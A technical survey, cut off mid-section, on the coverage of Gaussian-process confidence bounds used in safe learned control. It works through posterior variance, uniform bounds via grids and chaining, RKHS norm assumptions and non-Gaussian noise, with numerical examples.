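# Coverage of Gaussian-based confidence bounds for learned models under misspecification and non-Gaussian errors

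## Gaussian process regression, posterior standard deviations and coverage

A Gaussian-based confidence bound is a limit on the error of a function learned from data. It has the form μ(x) ± βσ(x), where μ(x) is a fitted model's prediction at the input x, σ(x) is the model's standard deviation for that prediction, and β is the number of standard deviations the bound extends to each side. Engineers use such bounds when a machine must respect a limit but nobody has a complete model of its behaviour, for example in robotics or in the tuning of medical devices. The bound's stated probability depends on assumptions about the unknown function and the measurement errors. Any mismatch between these assumptions and the process that produced the data is a misspecification, and Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, expect some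 in any realistic setting.

### The safety constraint

Suppose that a controller must keep some quantity above a limit. The engineer has a nominal model, often taken from physics, which predicts the next value of the quantity from the present state and the chosen action. The nominal prediction is off by an unknown amount f(x). *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) follows the usual recipe for learning this amount: subtract the nominal prediction from each measured transition, and treat what remains as noisy observations of f. The controller then accepts an action only if

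nominal prediction + μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ limit.

If the error bound holds at x, then f(x) is at least μ(x) − βσ(x), and the real next value cannot fall below the limit. A safety certificate is a proof or computed condition that guarantees the controller respects its constraint if the error bound holds.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-dimensional example in which the next state is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x). The action u must lie between −2.05 and 2.05, and the next state must not fall below 0.05x. The controller has no access to the true function, f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x). At x = 1, f is about −0.20, so any permitted u of at least 0.75 is safe. Suppose the fitted model gives a posterior mean μ = −0.20 and standard deviation σ = 0.05, and the error margin is βσ with β = 3. The margin adds 0.15 to the requirement,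 so u must be at least 0.90. If the model instead gives μ = 0 with the same σ, its error is four posterior standard deviations. The constraint then permits u = 0.70, which takes the next state to 0.00, below the limit of 0.05. A bound that is too wide can make the problem infeasible, since with μ = −0.20, a margin above 1.30 leaves no permitted action.

### Gaussian process regression

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, start from a probability distribution over functions, the prior. A Gaussian process assigns a random variable to every input, in such a way that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior mean is usually zero, so most of the modelling lies in the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

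k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

with an amplitude s and a length scale ℓ. The length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Under this kernel the correlation between two values of f is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The kernel also fixes how smooth f is. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain, draws from a squared-exponential prior are infinitely differentiable with probability one, while the Matérn kernels, another widely used family, produce rougher functions.

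The data are n pairs of an input xᵢ and a measurement yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, and the model treats the errors εᵢ as independent Gaussian variables with variance λ. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, which is again Gaussian at every input, with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the data inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the data inputs, y is the vector of measurements, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. Each data input near x reduces the variance from its prior value k(x, x).

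With a single measurement, s = 1 and λ = 0.01, the formulas give σ = 0.10 at the data input, 0.80 one length scale away, and nearly 1 beyond three length scales. These values describe the uncertainty about f. A new measurement at x also has its own error, so its variance is σ²(x) + λ. This difference matters when checking a bound against measured data.

The measurements y appear in the formula for μ but not in the formula for σ, so the posterior variance depends on where the data were taken and not on what was observed there. Rasmussen and Williams note this as a property of the Gaussian distribution. If the single measurement above is 0.5, an ordinary value under a prior with standard deviation 1, the posterior at that input is 0.495 ± 0.10. If the measurement is instead 50, which is fifty prior standard deviations from zero and strong evidence that the prior is wrong, the posterior is 49.5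 ± 0.10.

This holds for fixed kernel parameters, but in practice people fit them to data. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, report that control engineers often choose them by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data. The measured values then affect σ through the fitted amplitude, length scale and noise variance. However, one set of parameters serves the whole input domain, so unexpected measurements in one region do not change σ in that region alone. New measurements also stop affecting the parameters once fitting ends. In *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), as is typical, the parameters stay fixed while the error bound is computed.

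An example from Rasmussen and Williams shows how much the parameters matter. They generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and refitted the other parameters. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function turned sharply to match two neighbouring measurements that differed only by noise. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated real variation in the function as measurement error. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true values, but in this example the true kernel was among the candidates.

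### Coverage, pointwise and uniform

Coverage is the probability, over repeated data sets, that a bound contains the true value or function. If an engineer repeats the same experiment 1,000 times, computes a bound from a newly fitted model each time, and finds that about 950 of the bounds contain the truth, the coverage is about 95%. The nominal level is the coverage stated in advance, 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. A bound with a nominal level of 95% and a coverage of 80% fails 20% of the time, four times the stated rate of 5%.

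In this thought experiment the machine, and so f, stays the same while the measurement errors vary. Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety guarantees for control need a probability defined this way. Under the posterior distribution, f is random and the data are fixed, so a 95% posterior interval need not have 95% coverage for a given function.

It matters, too, whether the probability refers to one input or to all of them. A pointwise bound satisfies, for each x taken separately,

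P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A uniform bound puts all inputs inside the probability:

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If 100 inputs are far enough apart that their errors are independent, and pointwise coverage is exactly 95% at each, the bound holds at all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. In a real problem, errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so joint coverage falls less, but it still falls. The simplest fix is to divide the allowed failure probability among the inputs. For a total of 5% over 100 inputs, each may fail with probability 0.05%, which under a Gaussian error raises the multiplier on the posterior standard deviation from 1.96 to 3.48. An interval contains infinitely many inputs, so a proof of uniform coverage must also control how f and μ vary between grid points, or avoid using a grid.

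A controller visits many states and cannot restrict itself to those where its bound holds. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* about algorithms that search for the best input of an unknown function f while trying only inputs with f(x) above a threshold. They write that the posterior variance measures uncertainty at one point, whereas such an algorithm needs bounds that hold over the whole input set and, because it refits the model after every measurement, for all sample sizes at once. In their example of a failure, the function stays inside its band everywhere except around x = 1. The whole data set counts as a miss under a uniform criterion, but only the inputs around 1 count as misses under a pointwise one. Average coverage over inputs can therefore be high even when most data sets contain a miss somewhere.

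### Function norms and noise tails

Theorems about one fixed function f cannot use a prior over functions, so they must restrict f in some other way. The standard restriction is a bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel k. This space contains all weighted sums c₁k(·, x₁) + … + cₘk(·, xₘ) of kernel functions centred at any points, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the norm of a limit is the limit of the norms of the sums that converge to it. A norm bound B means that the norm of f is assumed, before any data arrive, to be at most B.

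The norm measures how hard it is to build f from the kernel. If a function must equal +1 at one input and −1 at another, under a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1, its norm must be at least 1.4 when the inputs are three length scales apart, 2.3 when they are one length scale apart, and 20 when they are a tenth of a length scale apart. A norm bound of B = 5 therefore allows this change over one length scale but not over a tenth of one. The norm also limits the function's height, since |f(x)| is at most the norm times √k(x, x). A value of B is meaningful only for a kernel with a specified length scale and amplitude.

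In this setting, the posterior standard deviation σ(x) can also be interpreted without treating the function as random. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, when the measurements have no error, σ(x) equals the largest prediction error at x over all functions of norm 1. The error for a function of norm at most B is therefore at most Bσ(x). Measurement errors add another term to this bound.

Assuming that f is a draw from the prior is different from assuming that f has a small RKHS norm, so a theorem proved under one assumption does not automatically hold under the other. If the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared-exponential kernel on an interval, a draw from the prior lies outside it with probability one. But Kanagawa and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS. Lederer and colleagues give the small size of the RKHS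 as a reason to work with the prior instead.

For the measurement errors the usual restriction is sub-Gaussian noise. An error ε with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with scale R if

E[exp(tε)] ≤ exp(t²R²/2) for every real t.

Gaussian errors with standard deviation R satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, and so do mean-zero errors of any distribution that never exceed R in size. Under this condition, an error exceeds 4R in size with probability at most 0.07%. If we know only that the errors have standard deviation R, the limit is 6.25%. Teutsch and colleagues note that some real quantities are not sub-Gaussian, such as errors in wind-power forecasts and the sizes of companies.

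The scale R is a property of the sensor, and λ is a model setting that users often match to R². However, the theorems of Fiedler and colleagues hold for any positive λ, as long as R is correct.

### Three places where a Gaussian assumption enters

A Gaussian assumption can enter a bound through the prior over functions, the measurement noise, and the normal table used to choose the multiplier.

The prior is misspecified when f is not the kind of function it assumes. Dry friction is an example, because the force jumps when the velocity changes sign, and a squared-exponential prior gives such a jump probability zero. The fitted mean smooths over the jump, and if the data near it are dense, σ is small where the error is large. A length scale that is too long also makes σ too small for functions without jumps, because σ grows too slowly away from the data. Similarly, theorems that assume a bound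 B on the RKHS norm of f do not apply if f is outside the RKHS or if B is smaller than the norm.

Errors in the noise model affect coverage through the posterior mean μ. Because μ is a weighted sum of the measurements, one gross outlier shifts it in proportion to the outlier's size, but σ does not change. Bias and correlation in the noise are harder to spot. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* that intervals which shrink as data accumulate may mislead if the noise is not independent with mean zero. In the one-input example, if the sensor always reads 0.05 too high, the bias is half a posterior standard deviation after one measurement, when σ is 0.10. After 100 measurements at the same input, σ is 0.01, so the same bias is five posterior standard deviations and the coverage is worse.

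If the user treats (f(x) − μ(x))/σ(x) as a standard Gaussian variable, the multiplier β comes from the normal table. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.64 for a one-sided 95% bound, which suffices for a controller that only has to respect a lower limit. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) applies the table to a control barrier condition, an inequality that keeps the state inside a safe set. The probability that the condition holds follows from the standard Gaussian distribution function, so a required probability of 99% means that the predicted value must exceed its threshold by 2.33 standard deviations. The control problem stays convex, so solvers handle it efficiently, but the probability applies to each point separately and not to all points jointly.

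Small samples mainly make the Gaussian table less accurate for converting multiples of the standard deviation into coverage. If the prior, the kernel parameters and the noise variance were all correct, the posterior would be exactly Gaussian and the table would be right for any n. In practice, the parameters are estimated from the same few data. For example, a 95% interval for the mean of five Gaussian measurements with unknown variance needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. Non-Gaussian measurement errors also matter more when data are few, because the error of μ contains a weighted sum of these errors, which tends towards a Gaussian shape when many contribute but keeps the shape of the individual errors when only two or three do.

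The multiplier β in a bound of the form μ ± βσ does not always come from the table. Some controllers use a constant set by hand, and the theorems for fixed functions compute β from B, R, δ and the data inputs. Lahr and colleagues derive a worst-case bound without using probability, by limiting the norm of f and the total energy of the errors. Their bound also consists of a posterior mean and a multiple of a posterior standard deviation. Unlike the multipliers above, theirs depends on the measured values. It falls when the data are harder to fit, because such data use up more of the allowed norm and energy.

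### Other models with bounds of the same form

A Bayesian linear model writes f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, with a fixed list of features φ and a Gaussian prior on the weights w. Its posterior is the same as that of a Gaussian process with kernel φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x′), where Σ is the prior covariance of the weights, so it gives the same kind of μ and σ. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* starts from the kernel and replaces it with finitely many trigonometric features to save computation. A Bayesian last layer takes its features from a trained neural network and puts the Gaussian prior only on the weights of the final layer. The formulas are exact for fixed features, but the network learned its features from data, so σ omits the uncertainty about them. With finitely many features, σ can also become small far from the data once the weights are well determined, even if no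 combination of the features matches f there.

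## Theory: coverage when the unknown function is drawn from the prior

Suppose the model's assumptions all hold: f is drawn from the prior, the engineer knows the kernel and its parameters, and the measurement errors are independent and Gaussian with variance λ. Then μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) contains f(x) with probability 95% given any data set, and so also on average over data sets. This remains true if an algorithm picks each input after seeing the earlier measurements, because the chosen inputs are no longer random once we condition on those measurements. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses this fact in its proofs.

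The 95% coverage is an average over both functions and measurement errors. To check it, a simulation must draw a new function from the prior in every run, add new errors, fit the model and record whether the interval contains f(x). The coverage is the fraction of runs in which it does.

### One unknown value and one measurement

The smallest example has a single unknown value f with prior N(0, 1) and one measurement y = f + ε, where ε is also N(0, 1). The posterior has mean μ = y/2 and variance σ² = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.96 × 0.707, or y/2 ± 1.386.

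Now hold f fixed and let only ε vary. The error of the posterior mean is

y/2 − f = (f + ε)/2 − f = (ε − f)/2,

so the interval contains f when |ε − f| ≤ 2.772. With Φ for the standard Gaussian distribution function, the coverage for a fixed f is

Φ(f + 2.772) − Φ(f − 2.772).

| True value f | Coverage of the 95% interval | Prior probability of a value at least this far from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
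| 1 | 96.2% | 32% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 0.006% |

When f also varies according to the prior, ε − f is Gaussian with variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The limit of 2.772 is 1.96 of these standard deviations, so coverage averaged over the prior is 95%. Coverage exceeds 95% for the draws of f within 1.13 of zero, which are about 74% of the total. In the average, these offset the remaining draws, for which coverage is lower and sometimes far lower.

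This happens because the posterior mean shrinks every measurement halfway towards zero, which makes the estimate more accurate if f is near zero and less accurate if it is not. At f = 4 a typical measurement is y = 4, and the interval runs from 0.61 to 3.39, which excludes f. More measurements at the same input reduce the shrinkage, so coverage at f = 4 rises from 11% with one measurement to 78.5% with ten and 93.3% with a hundred. In regression, this helps only where the data are dense. Far from all the data, μ returns to zero and σ to its prior value, so the interval's coverage there depends on how well the prior describes f.

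### From one input to a grid

Even with a pointwise failure probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent checks is 63%. A controller that checks its constraint ten times a second makes 1,000 checks in 100 seconds.

Dividing the allowed failure probability among the inputs works because of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are correlated. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds β in size with probability at most exp(−β²/2), so over m grid points the bound μ ± βσ fails somewhere with probability at most m exp(−β²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

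β = √(2 ln(m/δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 4.80 for 1,000 points and grows slowly with the number of points, reaching 6.07 for a million. Using exact Gaussian tail probabilities instead of the exponential bound would reduce the multiplier for 1,000 points to 4.42.

Srinivas and colleagues also need the bound to hold after every new measurement, because their algorithm searches for the maximum of f by measuring at the input with the largest μ + βσ each round. They allow round t a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²), which adds up to δ over infinitely many rounds. On 1,000 grid points with δ = 0.01, the multiplier at the hundredth round is 6.51. In simulations with functions drawn from the prior and δ = 0.1, they found by cross-validation that the search went better with β² divided by 5, which makes the multiplier 2.2 times smaller. This improvement in search speed does not show that the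 narrower band still covers f everywhere.

### From a grid to a continuous domain

A machine's state varies continuously. Srinivas and colleagues handle continuous domains by assuming that steep slopes are improbable under the prior and by using a grid in round t fine enough that f changes by at most 1/t² between neighbouring points. They need the bound only at the inputs their search algorithm tries and near the maximum of f, where they compare f with the posterior mean at the closest grid point. A controller needs the bound at any state it might reach, because it evaluates μ and σ there.

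Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) supply this in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* by also bounding how fast μ and σ can change. They assume that f is a draw from the prior, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance, that the domain is bounded and closed, and that f and the kernel have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_k, which limit their slopes. The proof runs as follows.

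1. Lay a grid over the domain so that every x has a grid point x′ within distance τ. Let M(τ) be the number of grid points.
2. Apply the union bound on the grid, with β = √(2 ln(M(τ)/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, |f(x′) − μ(x′)| ≤ βσ(x′) at all grid points.
3. Move from x′ to x. The function changes by at most L_f τ.
4. The posterior mean changes by at most L_μ τ, where L_μ = L_k √n ‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖. The data and the kernel determine this number.
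5. The posterior standard deviation changes by at most ω(τ) = √(2τL_k(1 + n‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ k_max)), where k_max is the largest value of the kernel.

Adding the changes gives, for all x in the domain at once and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + γ, with γ = (L_f + L_μ)τ + βω(τ).

The grid exists only in the proof, so τ can be arbitrarily small. A smaller τ shrinks γ but requires more grid points, which raises β. The change in σ is the hardest part to control, because ω(τ) falls only with the square root of τ. The table below shows the effect of τ for two input variables ranging over a square with sides of length 10, 81 measurements with noise variance 0.01, δ = 0.01, and a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude and length scale 1. The number of measurements, the noise variance and δ come from a simulation by Lederer and colleagues, who used τ = 10⁻⁸.

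| τ | Grid points (upper limit) | Multiplier β | Correction βω(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁶ | 6.1 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 9.6 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10²⁶ | 11.4 | 0.001 |

A reasonable-looking grid gives a correction of 60, which makes the bound useless for a function of size 1. Making the grid extremely fine nearly eliminates the correction, but requires a multiplier about twice the 4.80 that suffices for 1,000 points. Teutsch and colleagues, who reuse the grid argument for several kinds of non-Gaussian noise, describe the same trade-off in choosing the grid width.

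More data narrow the bound as long as σ falls quickly enough. Lederer and colleagues let τ shrink like 1/n², which makes β grow like √(ln n). The largest error over the domain tends to zero if σ falls faster than 1/√(ln n) at every input. The required rate is slow, but the data must reach every part of the domain.

A union bound over a single grid is loose because neighbouring points almost always fail together, yet each failure is counted separately. Chaining avoids much of this looseness by approximating each input with a sequence of points from finer and finer grids. It writes f(x) as a starting value plus the steps along the sequence, and bounds the steps, which get smaller as the grids get finer. According to *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026), this gives results similar to those from a single grid under much weaker smoothness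 assumptions. In *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, Liu and Kok (2025) use chaining to compute numerical bounds, replacing the textbook theorem's constant of exp(9/2), about 90, with a numerical integral. Their main result bounds the expected maximum of f over the domain using the kernel but not the posterior, so it cannot directly replace a band that narrows near the data and fails with a stated probability.

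### A slope limit from the prior

The limit L_f can come from physics, for example from a simplified model of the machine. If no such model exists, Lederer and colleagues derive it from the prior. When the kernel is smooth enough (they require continuous partial derivatives up to the fourth order), the slope of a draw is itself a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the mixed second derivative of k. The task is then to limit the maximum of this slope process. They first bound its expected maximum with an integral that counts how many small balls are needed to cover the domain. The Borell–TIS inequality then limits how far the actual maximum can exceed the expected one: for a process with standard deviation s′, the probability of exceeding it by c is at most exp(−c²/(2s′²)). For a single input on an interval of length r, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ_L the slope never exceeds

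L_f = s′√(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6 · max{s′, √(rL′)},

where L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. With several inputs, they apply the argument to each partial derivative and divide δ_L among them. The whole bound then fails with probability at most δ + δ_L.

The formula gives a much larger limit L_f than necessary. For a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude and length scale 1, an interval ten length scales long and δ_L = 0.01, it gives L_f = 112. Rice's formula, which describes how often a smooth Gaussian process crosses a level, shows that 3.6 is enough. Lederer and colleagues also found their constant to be 10 to 100 times too large in their simulation. The excess matters little because L_f is multiplied by τ in the bound. At τ = 10⁻⁸, a limit of 112 adds about one millionth.

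An engineer may know from physics that the unknown function's slope cannot exceed some limit. A Gaussian prior does not contain this knowledge, because a draw from it exceeds any fixed slope with positive probability. If the function respects the limit with 99% probability under the prior, then after conditioning on the limit, the failure probability is at most δ/0.99 instead of δ. If the prior probability is only 1%, the same argument guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 100δ, which is too weak to be useful, and the kernel parameters are probably wrong.

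### Which physical functions are draws from a prior?

The claim that the unknown function is drawn from the prior is easiest to defend when enough functions of the same kind have been recorded to estimate their covariance. Srinivas and colleagues used two such data sets. The first contains temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, taken every minute for five days. They computed the covariance between the sensors from the first two-thirds of the record and used it as the kernel matrix. Each function to be searched was then one simultaneous set of readings from the last third. They did the same with the second data set, which contains traffic speeds from 357 sensors on a Californian highway during the morning hours of one month's working days.

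Here "drawn from this prior" is a claim about frequencies that later readings can contradict. The prior is still an approximation, because having a covariance matrix does not make the distribution Gaussian. Traffic speeds, for example, could easily have two peaks, one for flowing traffic and one for jams. Readings one minute apart are also nearly identical, so five days contain far fewer independent functions than minutes. Srinivas and colleagues measured how well their search performed on these data but not how often the bound held, so the experiment makes the prior plausible but does not test the bound's coverage.

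Physical theory can also supply the prior. The height of the sea at a fixed place is close to Gaussian in moderate weather, because it is the sum of many independent waves. The position of a microscopic particle held in a liquid by a spring-like force is, to a good approximation, a Gaussian process in time whose covariance decays exponentially. But even an exactly Gaussian prior can fall outside the coverage proofs. In this idealization, the particle's path has no slope at almost every moment, so no L_f exists and the theorem of Lederer and colleagues does not apply. Srinivas and colleagues also exclude this kernel and conjecture that their result for continuous domains fails for it.

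A fleet of machines is an intermediate case. A manufacturer that has measured the friction in several hundred copies of the same joint can estimate how friction curves vary from copy to copy and use that as the prior for the next one. If the estimate is good, a 95% interval at a given speed and load contains the true friction for about 950 of 1,000 joints. This may be the right guarantee for the manufacturer, but the owner of an unusual joint gets less than 95% coverage, as with f = 4 in the one-measurement example.

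Most learned controllers are built for a single machine. Its masses, geometry and friction determine f, and there is no record of other functions to compare it with, so the prior describes what the engineer believes rather than how f varies across a fleet. The simulation of Lederer and colleagues shows how natural it is to slip from one reading to the other. Their true function is the fixed formula 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), which they chose rather than drew from the prior. The band they computed was wide, and they call it rather conservative, but their theorem does not give the probability that it contains that particular function.

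### For and against the Bayesian assumption

The main argument for the Bayesian assumption is practical. Theorems for a fixed function usually need a norm bound B, and Lederer and colleagues objected in 2021 that a suitable B can be hard to find even when f is known. An engineer is more likely to know how large a force can get, or how quickly it can change. Lederer and colleagues therefore propose building such knowledge into the prior. The engineer states likely extremes of f and its slopes, and the fitting procedure maximizes the marginal likelihood only over kernel parameters compatible with them. For the squared-exponential kernel, the amplitude s controls the height of the draws, and s/ℓ controls their steepness. Others can inspect and dispute the stated extremes more easily than a bare number for B.

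However, the constraints are weak because their upper limit on the height of draws is as cautious as the one for slopes. With one input, an interval ten length scales long and a failure probability of 0.01, the limit is about 35 times the amplitude. An engineer who knows that f reaches 2 can therefore exclude only amplitudes below 0.058. An amplitude of 0.06 passes, although under that prior a value of 2 lies 33 standard deviations from zero. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient. In a test on another fixed function, they drew the amplitude and the inverse length scale at random 1,000 times, both with a mean of 0.05. The constraints made violations of the error bound much less common but did not rule them out.

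A second argument for the prior is that it covers more functions than the RKHS. Draws under a squared-exponential kernel can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but they are smooth with probability one. Lederer and colleagues, who note that changing the kernel parameters changes only the probabilities and not the set of functions, therefore overstate the argument when they write that the possible draws make up all continuous functions. A theorem that holds with probability 1 − δ over draws can fail for every function with a kink, since all such functions together have probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues are more careful, stating that neither their theorem for draws from the prior nor their theorem for fixed functions contains the other.

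The failure probabilities are also hard to take literally. With 10¹⁸ grid points and δ = 0.01, the proof gives each point a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰, and no experiment can confirm that a Gaussian prior is accurate that far into its tails. However, the resulting width gives some protection against ordinary mistakes. If the true error at an input is Gaussian with twice the standard deviation that the model reports, a multiplier of 9.6 still covers 4.8 true standard deviations, enough for 1,000 points at a total failure probability of 1%. That protection is a by-product of a loose proof, and it disappears when a user replaces 9.6 with 2 or 3 to make the controller less conservative.

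The objection from the single-measurement example is the one that more careful modelling cannot remove. Even when the prior and the noise model are correct, bounds with 95% coverage on average over the prior can have only 11% coverage for the particular function being learned. An engineer who must certify one machine can either accept the average as a reasonable bet or assume a limit on how unusual f may be and require coverage for every function within that limit.

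## Theory: coverage for one fixed unknown function

The usual limit on how unusual f may be is the norm bound B. The guarantee must then hold for every function in the kernel's RKHS with norm at most B:

P( |f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙσₙ(x) for all x and all n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The subscript n marks quantities computed from the first n measurements. Only the measurement errors are random here. Each error must be sub-Gaussian with scale R given everything before it, including the choice of its input.

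In the one-measurement example, the prior and the error are both N(0, 1) and there is a single input, so the norm of f is |f|. With B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the plain posterior interval y/2 ± 1.39 contains f = 3 in only 41% of repetitions, so a valid bound has to be wider.

### Error from limited data and error from noise

Write the posterior mean as μ(x) = h(x)ᵀy, with weights h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), and the measurements as y = F + ε, where F holds the true function values at the data inputs and ε the measurement errors. Then

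f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − h(x)ᵀF] − h(x)ᵀε.

The bracket is the error that would remain if every measurement were exact. It comes from having too few data and from the smoothing that λ introduces. To limit it, use the defining property of an RKHS, that f(x) is the inner product of f with k(·, x). The bracket is therefore the inner product of f with the function

g = k(·, x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ),

and cannot exceed the norm of f times the norm of g. The squared norm of g is k(x, x) − 2h(x)ᵀk(x) + h(x)ᵀKh(x). Since k(x) = (K + λI)h(x), this simplifies to σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖², and so

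|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B √(σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²) + |h(x)ᵀε|.

Teutsch and colleagues prove this split as a lemma and use it to derive their error bounds. The limited-data part cannot be smaller without a further assumption, because a multiple of g with norm B attains it at x.

In the example, h = 1/2 and σ² = 1/2, so the limited-data part is 3 × √(1/2 − 1/4) = 1.50. The noise part is ε/2, which stays within 1.96/2 = 0.98 with probability 95% if the error is exactly Gaussian. The half-width is therefore 1.50 + 0.98 = 2.48. If we know only that the error is sub-Gaussian with R = 1, then ε/2 is sub-Gaussian with scale 1/2, the multiplier 1.96 becomes √(2 ln(2/δ)) = 2.72, and the half-width becomes 2.86.

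### Why σ alone is not enough

The posterior variance contains both parts:

σ²(x) = [σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²] + λ‖h(x)‖².

The bracket is the squared worst-case error from limited data for a function of norm 1, and λ‖h(x)‖² is the variance of the error from noise when the noise has variance λ. A Bayesian interval uses only the sum because, under the prior, both errors are Gaussian and their variances add. For a fixed f and fixed inputs, the error from limited data is the same bias in every repetition, so a bound that must hold for every f adds the two widths instead of their squares.

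Two inputs can therefore have the same σ but need bounds of different widths, so no single multiplier on σ is right for both. In the example, one measurement at the input leaves σ = 0.707. With a squared-exponential kernel, 100 measurements taken 0.83 length scales away leave the same σ, but their noise largely averages out, and nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from not having measured at the input. With B = 1 and Gaussian errors, the 95% half-width from the split is 1.48 for the single measurement and 0.84 for the 100 distant ones. With B = 10, the single measurement gives the narrower bound, with a half-width of 5.98 compared with 7.17.

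Teutsch and colleagues plot the same effect along an interval. In unexplored regions, σ is large and ‖h‖ is small. Where the data are dense, σ² approaches λ‖h‖².

### One multiplier for all inputs

The half-widths of 2.48 and 2.86 apply to one input and a sample size chosen in advance. Making the noise part uniform over inputs takes another step, because its weights h(x) change with x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two:

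|h(x)ᵀε| ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · Z, with Z² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

Z does not depend on x, so a limit on this single random number bounds the noise part at every input at once. The proof needs no grid, slope limit or union bound over inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all n,

Z² ≤ R² [ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)].

Replacing the limited-data part by the larger Bσ(x) then gives a bound of the form βσ(x) with

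β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B accounts for the complexity of f. The ratio R/√λ is the scale of the real errors relative to the noise level in the model, and it equals 1 when the user sets λ = R². The term 2 ln(1/δ) grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the term from 6.0 to 13.8.

The log-determinant measures how much the data could teach the model about f. It is a sum over the measurements,

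ln det(I + K/λ) = Σᵢ ln(1 + σ²ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ)/λ),

where σᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) is the posterior standard deviation at the i-th input just before the measurement there. A measurement where the model is already certain adds almost nothing. With k(x, x) = λ = 1, 100 measurements at the same input give a log-determinant of 4.6, and 100 measurements at inputs too far apart to be correlated give 69.3. More varied data have more independent ways to mislead the fit, so β must be larger, even though σ falls at each new input.

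In the example, the determinant is 2, so β = 3 + √(0.69 + 5.99) = 5.59, and the half-width is 5.59 × 0.707 = 3.95. The table compares the four intervals, with coverage computed for a Gaussian error and f = 3, the hardest value that B allows.

| Interval after one measurement | Half-width | Coverage at f = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posterior interval | 1.39 | 41.0% |
| Split, Gaussian error | 2.48 | 97.5% |
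| Split, sub-Gaussian error | 2.86 | 99.7% |
| Log-determinant formula | 3.95 | above 99.9999% |

The smallest half-width around y/2 that gives 95% coverage for every f between −3 and 3 is 2.32. The split with a Gaussian error gives a half-width close to this. The log-determinant formula gives one that is 70% wider, partly because its guarantee also covers all later sample sizes.

### Inputs that depend on earlier measurements

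A search algorithm chooses its next input based on earlier results. When a controller learns from its own trajectory, its inputs depend on earlier errors even without deliberate selection, because each error is part of the next state and therefore of the next input. This dependence can bias the fit even if every error has mean zero. Suppose that f = 0 at some input, the errors are standard Gaussian, and an algorithm measures there a second time only if the first reading is positive. A negative first reading is then left as it is, while a positive one is averaged with a second reading whose expected value is zero. The average of the readings at that input therefore has an expected value of −0.20.

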